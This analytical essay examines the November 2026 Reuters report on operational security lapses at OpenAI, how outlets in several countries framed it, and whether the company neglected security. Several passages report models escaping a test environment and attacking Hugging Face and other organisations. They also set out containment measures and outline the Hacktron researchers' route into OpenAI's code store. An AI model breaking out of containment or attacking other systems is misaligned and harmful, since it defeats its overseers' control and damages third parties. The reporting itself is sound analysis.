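# Reactions to the November 2026 reports of security lapses at OpenAI

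## What Reuters reported on 3 November 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is one of a few frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others. In early November 2026, the news agency Reuters published *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), an account of how OpenAI had guarded its technology. Reuters reported that some staff had complained inside the company since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said its controls were so weak that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about its technology. OpenAI disputes that it neglected the risk.

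The report came three weeks after the US Justice Department announced a charge against an OpenAI engineer over a recording device in an executive conference room. Reuters wrote that some former employees were not surprised by the discovery.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters text, presents the complaints as part of a tension across the whole field. AI has become a strategic asset for the United States since ChatGPT came out, which puts pressure on American companies to keep it from foreign rivals. But extra security can slow the work and might complicate the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), Reuters also noted that both companies' comparatively open research practices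 help them recruit and encourage creative work.

### What a frontier lab has to protect

A lab can lose two quite different things, and people arguing about OpenAI's security don't always have the same one in mind.

Model weights are the numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves. They are stored in very large files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough chips can run the model. A rival with the weights of an unreleased OpenAI system could therefore use it without paying to train it.

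Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how a lab designs and trains its models, such as which training methods worked and which failed. A thief can steal them without accessing the weights, because they are in code, documents and engineers' messages. OpenAI has lost this kind of information before. Hackers got into the company's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technologies, according to newspaper reporting recounted by Fortune (2024). OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

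A monorepo is a single store that holds most of a company's code. It lets engineers work across many projects at once but, as Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, it does not isolate those projects from each other as separate repositories do. Plumb's example is OpenAI's monorepo, which researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got into in less than 72 hours. They began with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and chained two critical vulnerabilities to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then reached the monorepo through one employee's environment in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They opened one harmless pull request (a proposal to change code) and stopped without reading the source code, so the exercise showed that an intruder could get in but not how much one would have learned.

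Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. The recording device is the obvious example, if the allegation is true. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) concerns an OpenAI engineer whom the company dismissed.

Operational security covers the everyday practices that keep sensitive information from people who should not have it, such as controlling who can read each Slack channel and withdrawing employees' access to a project when they change teams. One such practice is compartmentalisation, which gives each employee access only to the information their work requires. Most of the specific complaints that Reuters collected were about too little compartmentalisation.

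### What employees alleged and how OpenAI answered

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT became a product. Some of those employees concluded that management was more focused on keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than on security. Reuters said the complaints spanned years and that some details were new, which implies that others were already public.

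OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, made a similar point in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), saying that the company had "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". The employees and the company could both be right, because a firm can spend money on security from early on and still leave gaps that its engineers notice. Neither Widmann's statement nor Knight's covers what leaders did with any particular warning.

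In the text that AsiaOne carried, the five people said that anyone with permission to read OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. This was because OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. Reuters added that the monorepo was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material.

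OpenAI gave three answers on this point:

- Much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls.
- The monorepo does not contain all of its code.
- The monorepo does not contain critical details of its models, including the weights.

These answers narrow the allegation more than they contradict it. A store can hold most of a company's code without holding all of it. "Much of" the most sensitive work leaves some out, and outsiders can't judge how much. The answer on weights is the clearest of the three, since it means that an employee browsing the monorepo would not find them. But the employees were worried about algorithmic secrets, the technical details of projects. Whether OpenAI's answer addresses that worry depends on what the company counts as a "critical detail", and a training technique could be valuable to a competitor even if nobody at OpenAI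 had classed it as critical.

All five people also discussed OpenAI's research documentation, much of which the company had kept on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some employees feared that a motivated person could find crucial information there even without studying the code. One of the five sources and OpenAI both said that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. Their statements leave open how long the wider access lasted and who used it.

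Fewer people complained about internal testing tools. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation, three sources said that researchers changed the tools they used for testing AI systems, and that these changes did not always go through regular security reviews. EconoTimes summarises the same passage as saying that the internal environments in which OpenAI tests its models did not get regular security reviews. The difference matters somewhat, because the first version describes lapses in an existing process, while the second suggests there was hardly a process at all. The concern is reasonable in either case, because a test environment gives a model tools and computing resources, and a flaw in it may give an intruder the same.

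OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In that reply, it neither confirmed nor denied what the three people said about the past, though it would probably have said so if it had always done such reviews.

Finally, two people said that OpenAI had begun to change its strategy. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. One of the two said that in August Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto its security infrastructure. EconoTimes reported a similar figure from OpenAI itself, which said that 25% of its "product engineers" took part in its previous security sprint (its name for a period in which engineers leave their usual work to find and fix weaknesses). The job titles differ slightly, but the two statements very likely describe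 the same exercise.

### How far unnamed sources carry the report

Reuters did not name any of the five people. This is ordinary, since people who work or have worked at a frontier lab usually owe it confidentiality and may own shares in it. But readers have to rely on Reuters's judgement of who these people are, what they saw and what they might want. Agreement among five people is much more convincing than one person's account if they know things independently, but less so if they are friends from the same team describing the same meetings. Readers can't tell which of these Reuters had.

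The statements also differ in kind, and anonymity damages some of them more than others. That OpenAI kept most of its code in one place is something an engineer there sees every day, and something that the company could have flatly denied. It qualified the point instead, so the claim is on fairly firm ground. That management cared more about competitors is a conclusion which some staff drew from conversations. Even a perfect transcript of those conversations would only show what leaders said, and employees who lose an argument over priorities are not the best judges of why they lost it. (Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has publicly expressed much the same view, so at least one person has put a name to it.)

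The claim that foreign governments could easily obtain secrets is a judgement about what an attacker could have done. Reuters described no theft that resulted from the practices its sources criticised. Radar Digital notes that the accounts do not by themselves demonstrate any leak, show how large the weaknesses are today, or establish that every old warning went unanswered. No one has shown that these practices made the recording device possible.

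None of this proves that OpenAI's secrets stayed inside the company. Competent spies try to leave no evidence for journalists to find, and the public learned of the messaging breach only in July 2024, more than a year after OpenAI had told its staff. The absence of a documented theft should make readers less confident that one occurred, but perhaps only slightly.

Five people who know OpenAI from the inside also can't establish whether its security was worse than its competitors'. Reuters mentions Google and Anthropic as the rivals that OpenAI's management was watching, and describes Anthropic as preparing for a listing and having a fairly open research culture. *Funcionários da OpenAI alertaram por anos sobre falhas de segurança* (Antonelli, 2026), a retelling for the Brazilian technology site Olhar Digital, refers in its subheading to cases of improper access and intrusion at all three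 companies. If all three have had such cases, that is evidence against weak protection being peculiar to OpenAI, but it doesn't show which company's protection was weakest.

The Reuters report is easy to confuse with a New York Times story from five weeks earlier, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), about two employees who e-mailed executives their concerns about the testing of new models. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 gives more detail in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The employees thought that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and so could neither gauge how advanced the technology was nor make sure that it was safe. Executives answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time. Models later broke out of the test environment and attacked the AI start-up Hugging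 Face and other organisations.

Those warnings were about keeping a model under control, whereas the warnings in the Reuters report were about protecting secrets from theft. The newspaper's reporters had seen the e-mails, so the existence and wording of the warnings in them do not depend on anyone's memory, but Reuters cited people for the warnings from before ChatGPT. A dated memo to the board, with a reply, would be better evidence of what leaders knew than five more unnamed sources.

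### From September to the end of November 2026

The Reuters report came out amid other security news about OpenAI. The order of events matters for judging the company's response. OpenAI reassigned engineers in August, before any of the coverage below, but announced its next sprint only one day before Reuters published. Reuters had sent the company questions before publication, but there is no evidence that they prompted the announcement.

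- **18 September.** Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, covers the Hacktron researchers' route into OpenAI's code store. They had used Anthropic's Claude models to help find it.
- **29 September.** The New York Times publishes its story about the two employees' e-mails. Independent researchers also describe flaws that let them see OpenAI staff messages, internal code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and say that the company at first brushed them off, according to 凤凰网.
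- **30 September.** OpenAI finds the recording device, by Radar Digital's dating.
- **9 October.** Federal agents arrest the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national.
- **13 October.** The Justice Department announces the arrest and the charge. Associated Press reports that OpenAI has dismissed Alfozan.
- **2 November.** OpenAI says that researchers from an outside company, Cathedral Systems, will join its next security sprint. It also plans to raise its rewards for reports of critical flaws more than fourfold. It sets no date for either, EconoTimes notes.
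- **3 November.** Reuters publishes its report on the employees' warnings. Reprints and retellings follow within a day in Singapore, India and Brazil.
- **24 November.** OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves against state espionage, reports Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

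## How media in different countries framed the report

Within two days of publication, outlets in at least six countries had reprinted, translated or summarised the Reuters report. Most stayed fairly close to it, but the Russian technology site 3DNews went further, claiming in its 4 November headline that OpenAI had for years neglected protection against espionage for the sake of the AI race and that its developments were now under threat.

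Four details show how far a retelling moved from the original: who makes the claim, what motive they give, what consequence follows, and whether OpenAI responds. The text that AsiaOne reprinted attributes the claims to five unnamed people. It presents the motive as a conclusion that "some staffers" drew after talking to leaders, and says only that outsiders could possibly obtain sensitive information. It includes a response from OpenAI's spokesperson before the first subheading.

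Reuters did push readers towards an espionage interpretation in one way, by opening with the recording device and the former employees who weren't surprised by it before giving any detail about code or documents. Someone who read only the opening could easily think the old warnings had been about spies in conference rooms.

### The 3DNews headline

AsiaOne wrote in its headline that employees "warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say". 3DNews made OpenAI the subject of its headline, used the word "neglected", and left out both the employees and the sources. AsiaOne's claim that employees gave warnings could be true whatever the state of the company's defences. "Neglected" judges the company, and implies that OpenAI knew what it ought to do and didn't do it.

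3DNews also wrote that OpenAI had neglected its defences "for years", whereas in the original "for years" described how long employees had been warning. Repeated warnings don't necessarily mean years of neglect, because a company can fix one weakness and then hear complaints about the next. The employees would probably have preferred the Russian wording. When AsiaOne's text puts their case to OpenAI, it describes their view that management did not act on the issues they raised. But the 3DNews headline stated this view as fact.

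"Protection against espionage" is also narrower than "operational security". The weaknesses that employees described would expose OpenAI not only to spies but also to criminals, competitors and careless colleagues. Reuters mentioned several kinds of outsider, of which 3DNews kept only the most dramatic, foreign governments.

3DNews turned the claim that managers were more focused on competitors than on security into a claim about motive. Managers could have focused mostly on competitors and still paid for decent defences, but "for the sake of the AI race" means that someone at OpenAI chose to give up security to gain speed. The former researcher Will DePue came closer to saying this in an X post quoted in AsiaOne's text, but he was writing about AI leaders in general.

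The last part of the headline, about developments now under threat, is not in the original text. The original gives a mixed picture of the present, describing both OpenAI's recent repairs and the new help that AI agents could give an intruder. The Russian wording is true of every frontier lab in a weak sense, but because it directly follows an accusation of neglect, it implies that the neglect caused the threat, which Reuters did not report.

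3DNews presented what five people believed as settled fact. That doesn't make its headline false. Every part except the last is based on something in the wire story, and some of it may turn out to be right.

### Reprints and close translations

AsiaOne, in Singapore, kept the attribution in its headline. The Deccan Chronicle, in India, ran the text under the Reuters byline but left "sources say" off the end of the headline. This omission matters little because the employees' warnings are among the least contested parts of the story. OpenAI's reply disputed that it had neglected security but did not dispute that employees had complained. The Deccan Chronicle's subheading also kept "some" before "company staffers".

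The Chinese portal 凤凰网 translated much of the text on the morning of 4 November, crediting the news agency in its first sentence. It ran *OpenAI高管会议室被安放窃听设备，前员工称此前已警告安全漏洞多年* (2026) under a different headline, in which it asked whether the bugging could have been avoided and added that, according to sources, OpenAI employees had warned of security holes for years. The question encourages readers to connect the warnings with the recording device. That is a reasonable question, but the warnings the sources described were mostly about code and documents. Stricter code permissions don't stop anyone from hiding a recorder in a room, though they might have limited what the engineer could look up. According to a court filing cited in AsiaOne's text, he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

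Otherwise 凤凰网 was careful. It kept the words "some employees" and "concluded", and it translated the spokesperson's general denial in full, including her remark that protecting the technology is a matter of national importance. But its version ends there, so readers learned that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, but not that OpenAI had answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories.

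DePue wrote that AI leaders put speed first even when the threat comes from "our greatest national adversaries". 凤凰网's Chinese translation omitted "our" and referred to the most powerful national adversaries. DePue was an American insider writing about America's rivals, but a Chinese reader could take the translated sentence as a remark about strong states in general. The portal also placed an unattributed subheading above the passage, to the effect that the speed of AI development matters more.

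In Bangladesh, bdnews24 published *নিরাপত্তা দুর্বলতা নিয়ে আগেই সতর্ক করেছিলেন ওপেনএআই কর্মীরা* (2026) on 5 November. The headline means that OpenAI employees had already warned about security weaknesses. In the subheading, former employees say that OpenAI is creating risks to its technology and important information by trying to keep up with its rivals. The 3DNews headline is nearly the same in content, and also presents the race as the cause of the danger, but it doesn't attribute the claim to anyone.

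The Bangladeshi site bdnews24 made small changes to the agency's text. It described the risk in the present tense, although most of the complaints concerned past practice. It also called the five sources former and current insiders, while the agency had called them only people familiar with the matter. Its wording on theft was milder, saying that employees feared outsiders might obtain secrets fairly easily, whereas the agency wrote that employees argued outsiders could.

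### Wider and milder versions

Olhar Digital, in Brazil, used a headline close to the original, but Antonelli's subheading widened the story to include Google and Anthropic. It presents the intrusions as a sign of how hard it is to protect AI research, which makes OpenAI look more like an example of the problem than a culprit. The browser tab title is even more favorable to OpenAI, saying the company is strengthening security after years of warnings about flaws.

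Olhar Digital's search-engine description of the page is harsher than either. It dates the warnings to years before ChatGPT and refers to gaps that exposed code and meetings. The agency wrote that complaints went on for years and that some came before ChatGPT. Olhar Digital combined these claims and so moved the start of the trouble back to about 2020. Someone who saw only the search result may have read a harsher version than someone who opened the page.

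EconoTimes put OpenAI's repairs first, with the headline "OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings", which leads with the company's announcement of 2 November and puts the warnings in a subordinate clause. The article says who told whom at nearly every step and includes OpenAI's answers on the code store and tool reviews. But it doesn't mention foreign governments, so someone who read only this version wouldn't know that anybody had alleged that spying would be easy. It also leaves out the employees' conclusion that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, and describes only a tension between protecting technology and maintaining the pace of development. Each sentence is accurate, but the article gives a much milder picture than the original report. It differs from the original about as much as 3DNews does, though in the opposite direction.

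Radar Digital, which publishes in Portuguese, Spanish and English, was the most cautious about consequences. It told readers that nobody had shown a leak or a link to the recording device, and it reported the motive as something some employees believed. It also dropped the claim that foreign governments could get in with relative ease, and mentioned them only as one of the threats OpenAI says it defends against. In the English version, the spokesperson's quotation appears to have been translated into Portuguese and back, because its wording differs from the version AsiaOne printed. The meaning is the same, except that the remark about national importance is missing.

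The Chinese technology site DoNews ran the least reliable version. Its one-paragraph brief, *OpenAI高管会议室现窃听设备，内部安全漏洞引质疑* (2026), carries a disclaimer that an AI model generated it. The brief credits five insiders but doesn't mention the news agency. It reports an accusation that OpenAI valued speed over security, then states without attribution that the company's code store and open handling of documents made it easy to reach sensitive information without authorisation. This reverses the employees' complaint, which was that too many people had authorisation. The brief also describes the engineer as the person involved, without a qualifier such as "alleged", and wrongly dates the discovery of the device to October, when OpenAI disclosed it. It mentions the repairs under way at OpenAI but not the company's denial.

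The table compares only headlines and subheadings, since many people read no further.

| Outlet and headline (in English) | Who makes the claim | Motive | Consequence | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaOne, Singapore: OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say | Employees, through sources | None | None | Absent |
| Reuters in the Deccan Chronicle, India: the same without "sources say" | Employees | None | None | Absent |
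| 3DNews, Russia: OpenAI neglected protection against espionage for years for the sake of the AI race; its developments are under threat | Nobody | The AI race | Developments under threat | Absent |
| 凤凰网, China: Could the bugging have been avoided? Sources say OpenAI employees warned of security holes for years | Employees, through sources | None | Hints at the recording device | Absent |
| DoNews, China: Listening device found in OpenAI executive meeting room; internal security holes raise questions | Nobody | None | Hints at the recording device | Absent |
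| bdnews24, Bangladesh: OpenAI employees had already warned about security weaknesses | Former employees | Keeping up with rivals | Risk to technology and information | Absent |
| Olhar Digital, Brazil: OpenAI employees warned for years about security flaws in the company's systems | Employees | None | Intrusions at three companies | Absent |
| EconoTimes: OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings | Staff, through Reuters | None | None | Comes first |
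| Radar Digital: OpenAI received internal security alerts since before ChatGPT, Reuters reveals | Five sources, through Reuters | None | None | In the subheading |

One or two outlets per country are too few to attribute these differences to national politics, even with a Russian outlet at one end of the range. The two Chinese items differ from each other far more than 凤凰网 differs from the Singaporean reprint, and the more likely explanation is that a person wrote one and a machine wrote the other.

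### The same framing before November

3DNews was not the first outlet to suggest neglect. Five weeks earlier, The New York Times had used the word "ignored" in a headline about the two employees who e-mailed executives over the testing of new models. The Times had better grounds for a strong word than 3DNews did, because its reporters had seen the e-mails. But the executives had replied, so "overruled" would have been more accurate than "ignored".

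That story also had different evidence of motive. In September the executives themselves gave the schedule as their reason, whereas in November employees inferred the motive. A release date is related to a race against competitors, but they aren't the same. The Straits Times ran its reprint of the New York Times article with a box of AI-generated summary points, which reduced the exchange to a claim that the company ignored the concerns to meet release deadlines.

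On 30 September the Chinese site DoNews published 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a retelling based on another Chinese site's account of the American article. The headline is a little harsher than the original because it says top management chose to ignore the warnings. But the DoNews article names its sources, reports the two employees' statement that no extra safety controls followed, and includes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's reply that the company takes every security report seriously. Its attribution was much better than that of the machine-written brief DoNews ran five weeks later.

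The race between AI labs already appeared in that coverage as an explanation for the lapses. 杨 quotes Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, as saying that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast in four years and was more focused on beating its competitors than on hardening its infrastructure. 杨 attributes this opinion to a named specialist, which the 3DNews headline did not do.

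The espionage framing began in October, with the arrest. Bhutia (2026), in *Espionage Comes For AI*, a feature for the Indian magazine Open, treated the case as a sign of things to come. The magazine wrote under its main picture that the discovery "may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm". "Confirmed" was premature, because prosecutors had brought a charge but no court had ruled on it. The subheading is more careful and calls the employee "accused", but the title that the magazine set for search engines describes an employee "caught" planting devices, when the charge concerned only one.

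By 4 November, anyone following the news had already seen stories about neglect in September and espionage in October. The 3DNews headline reads as if its writer fitted the new story to those earlier ones. There is no direct evidence of that, and a writer in a hurry could have reached the same wording from the wire text alone.

### One wire story behind nine items

All nine November items in the table derive from a single wire story. Two are reprints and seven are rewrites. None of the rewriters appears to have found anyone who knew about the warnings beyond the five people in the original. EconoTimes and Radar Digital added OpenAI's announcement of its next security sprint, which was not part of the wire story's account of the complaints. The announcement covers the company's plans and is not evidence of whether it listened to staff in 2022.

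The number of headlines shouldn't raise anyone's confidence, because the stories from Singapore, Dhaka and Beijing all rely on the same five people. The New York Times did independent reporting, but on different warnings, so its work supports only the general idea that OpenAI's executives sometimes put schedules ahead of employees' concerns.

Searches in German and Arabic turned up no retelling. Finding none in Arabic is slightly surprising, since the engineer is a Saudi national, but a search can easily miss one. The only Spanish version is Radar Digital's own edition. The comparison doesn't cover French, Japanese or Korean outlets, or editorials and columns, so their absence shows nothing about how they framed the report. All nine items are news, and a columnist could have argued that OpenAI was negligent without attributing that view to anyone, which a news writer should do.

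### Three claims in one headline

The 3DNews headline combines three claims that need different evidence.

The claim of neglect is that OpenAI's leaders knew about weaknesses for years and did too little about them. Judging it requires knowing what leaders did after particular warnings and what would have been enough. Five people's memories of having complained don't help establish either.

Easy espionage is the claim that a foreign government could get OpenAI's secrets without much effort. This could be true even if OpenAI had not been negligent, because a strong intelligence service can probably get past defences that are good by the standards of a technology company. A careless company, meanwhile, might avoid theft if nobody capable had tried. The difficulty also depends on the secret, since research notes in a chat channel are much easier to steal than model weights.

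The claim that competition in the AI race led OpenAI to neglect security can only be true if OpenAI did neglect it. There are also more mundane possible explanations, such as the company growing faster than its procedures or researchers wanting to read each other's work. Evidence for the claim would be a security decision that OpenAI's leaders would have made differently if Google and Anthropic had been further behind.

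## Whether OpenAI neglected security

Critics can accuse almost any company of neglect after a breach, so testing the accusation requires a stricter definition. One workable definition is that OpenAI neglected security if its leaders knew of a serious risk, could have reduced it, and did not act in reasonable time. All three conditions must be true of the same risk.

This standard is harder to meet than the one in the employees' complaint, which was that management did not act on their concerns. People who care about security nearly always want more of it than they get, so Reuters could probably find five such people at any large technology company.

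Whether OpenAI neglected security also depends on what better security would have cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Nobody outside OpenAI can put numbers on these. But much of the loss from a stolen training method would fall on parties other than OpenAI's shareholders, including the US government, which regards AI as a strategic asset. A decision that was sensible for OpenAI could therefore still leave a risk that the government would find unacceptable.

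### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Only Reuters's five sources describe what OpenAI's leaders heard before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The evidence from 2023 onwards is better because some of the people involved have given their names and OpenAI has responded to them.

The fullest account of the early 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging is the New York Times article that The Star reprinted in July 2024. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security and did not tell the FBI.

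The executives may well have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but that is a strange reason to feel reassured, since a foreign intelligence service could presumably have used the same route. After April 2023, neither the executives nor the board could say they didn't know that outsiders might read internal research discussions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on the safety of future AI systems, gave the board a more general warning. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. He showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Management was very unhappy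 about this, he said, and gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. It accused him of leaking because he had shared a document with outside researchers, but he said the company had also told him the memo was a major reason.

Liz Bourgeois, then OpenAI's spokeswoman, told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. She said that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, and that the company had dealt with the incident and told its board before he joined.

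Aschenbrenner put the incident a few weeks after his memo, when he worked at OpenAI, but Bourgeois put it before Aschenbrenner joined. They may have meant different incidents, in which case there was a second one that OpenAI has not described, or one of them may have had the order wrong.

OpenAI accepts that Aschenbrenner raised concerns about security and disputes only whether he was right and why he lost his job. That dispute hardly matters to the question of what leaders knew. He isn't a neutral witness, since by the time he spoke publicly he had been dismissed and was starting an investment firm based on the idea that very powerful AI was close. But he wrote the memo before either of those things happened, about three years before the Reuters report. It is the best evidence that someone warned the board specifically about theft by foreign governments.

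The dismissal could also lead staff to believe that warning the board can get them fired. Leaders would then hear fewer warnings, and it would be their own fault that they knew less. OpenAI denies that it punished Aschenbrenner for the memo or that speaking out was the reason it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

A company can also learn of a weakness from outsiders' bug reports. A good bug report is much more precise than a memo because it identifies the flaw and shows how to reproduce it. The independent researchers who had found a way to read OpenAI's staff messages told The New York Times in September 2026 that the company initially disregarded them.

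"Initially" could mean a day or two months, and the difference matters. Companies that invite bug reports receive many worthless ones, and a tired reviewer will sometimes reject a valid one. According to The Straits Times's summary of the same New York Times article, OpenAI claims that it acts promptly on reported issues. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of bug hunters, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If OpenAI fixed these flaws within that time, few security people would call it neglect.

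Still, these bugs are probably the strongest single piece of public evidence that OpenAI was slow to reduce a risk of theft it knew about. A hacker read employees' internal discussions in 2023, and in 2026 outside researchers found that they could read employees' internal communications. The flaws were very likely different, and attackers now have better tools (the Hacktron researchers used an AI model to help get into OpenAI's code store). But a company that took the 2023 theft seriously would be expected to guard its messages especially well.

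### Keeping spies out and keeping models in

Much of the September article is about containment, which means keeping a model under test from acting on systems it should not touch. A lab could be excellent at containment and poor at keeping out spies, or the reverse.

Readers understandably merged the two problems. The New York Times headline used the word "security" for both, and the article linked them explicitly, with employees and outside researchers describing a pattern in which OpenAI did not prioritise security across several areas of the company. Translation added to the confusion because Chinese, Russian and Portuguese each have an everyday word that covers both safety and security. A retelling in those languages loses the distinction unless the writer adds words to restore it.

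The case for neglect is stronger on containment. Two employees warned in writing, executives overruled them, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July 2026.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) covers the changes OpenAI announced in August. The company tightened sandboxing (isolating a running model from other systems), network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI could do this in August, it could have done at least some of it when the e-mails arrived, although the measures would have been harder to justify before anything had gone wrong. However, nobody has shown that the monitoring these two employees wanted would have stopped the models.

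Some of this carries over to espionage. The same executives, or people close to them, presumably decide about both risks, and in at least one case they put a release schedule ahead of a warning. The remedies also overlap, since tighter permissions and network limits make it harder both for a model to get out and for an intruder to take files. But the e-mails don't show that anyone at OpenAI rejected a specific proposal to protect secrets. The September article is evidence about a different risk and doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the threat of spies.

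### What OpenAI could have done earlier

Reuters's sources worried most that too many employees could read too much. Limiting this access requires no new technology, since GitHub and Slack both let a company restrict who can open a repository or a channel.

A company can restrict access to sensitive code without breaking up its monorepo. Two Google engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, wrote in 2016 that Google kept almost all of its code in one store that nearly all of its engineers could read, but controlled access to a few especially sensitive files more tightly. So having a monorepo isn't negligent in itself. The question is whether and when OpenAI restricted access to the parts that a competitor would pay for.

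Compartmentalisation makes it harder for staff to read each other's work, which is a real loss in a research company. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which staff had to be admitted to a project before they could see it or even discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI had already applied the policy to o1, a model released in September 2024. Staff found the policy difficult at first. These drawbacks make an earlier refusal to compartmentalise understandable, but OpenAI's use of the policy also shows that it could tolerate them once it decided to.

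For software flaws, however, OpenAI says that new models let it examine its systems more deeply than before. This is plausible, because AI became much better at finding vulnerabilities in 2026, and some of the flaws that OpenAI fixed that summer may have taken far more work to find in 2023. It would be unfair to blame the company for not using tools that didn't exist.

### How long is reasonable

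As the risk became more serious over the years, a sensible company would have dealt with it faster. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI was a fairly small research lab. Employees who warned then that foreign governments could get its secrets saw the risk earlier than most people, but a manager who put the problem off for a year was making an ordinary mistake, if it was a mistake at all. The same delay after April 2023 is harder to excuse, because by then the company had suffered a theft from its messaging system and ChatGPT had made it famous.

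AI agents raised the risk again by making the monorepo easier to search. OpenAI sells a coding agent, so its leaders should have been among the first to notice that a confusing codebase no longer hid its contents.

### What OpenAI did, and when

OpenAI took steps to improve security between the early warnings and the summer of 2026, so the most extreme form of the accusation, that it did nothing for years, is false. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board. In October 2024 it hired Dane Stuckey from the data company Palantir as its chief information security officer. Appointments don't fix vulnerabilities by themselves, but a company that wanted to ignore espionage would be unlikely to put a former head of an intelligence agency on its board.

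The bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, also started early. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), OpenAI launched the programme in April 2023 and had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025. That month it raised the top payment from $20,000 to $100,000, as it announced in *Security on the path to AGI*.

OpenAI's bug bounty increase in November 2026 was smaller at the top than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the base payment for an exceptional critical flaw stayed at $100,000, and only bonuses can take it to $172,000. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. OpenAI also promised to pay the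 difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

OpenAI's defenders would probably cite the August 2026 reassignment of engineers first. Reuters's source called them "production engineers" and OpenAI called them "product engineers". OpenAI's term is more likely to be right, because the company knows its own job titles and a source or reporter could easily mishear one word as the other.

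At technology companies, product engineers build the features that customers use, while production engineers usually keep the live systems running and already work close to security. Moving a quarter of the product engineers off new features is therefore a bigger sacrifice than moving a quarter of the production engineers, and stronger evidence of the company's priorities. But according to EconoTimes, OpenAI said only that these engineers took part in the sprint, not that Thibault Sottiaux reassigned them. That could include engineers who spent two weeks on the sprint and then went back to building features.

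Neither phrase means a quarter of all OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives more detail on what was very likely the same sprint. The company declared an internal "code red" and mobilised more than 250 people from its security, research and applied teams. If that number included a quarter of the product engineers, OpenAI had at most about a thousand product engineers, and probably fewer.

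OpenAI said in its 2 November post, *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, that researchers from the security company Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's teams, using its models, to challenge its defences. In the post, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, called OpenAI's approach an important example. His opinion shouldn't count for much, because he is a business partner describing a joint project that had not begun. More recently, OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, according to Constantin.

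The table sets these measures against the kind of weakness that each one mainly reduces.

| When | What OpenAI did | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Launched bug bounties | Software flaws |
| June and October 2024 | Appointed Nakasone and Stuckey | Nothing directly |
| By July 2025 | Introduced information tenting | Too many staff seeing sensitive work |
| March 2025 | Raised the top bounty fivefold | Software flaws |
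| August 2026 | Ran the first security sprint | Software flaws |
| August 2026 | Tightened test environments and paused a training run | Models getting out |
| November 2026 | Raised most bounties and announced another sprint | Software flaws |
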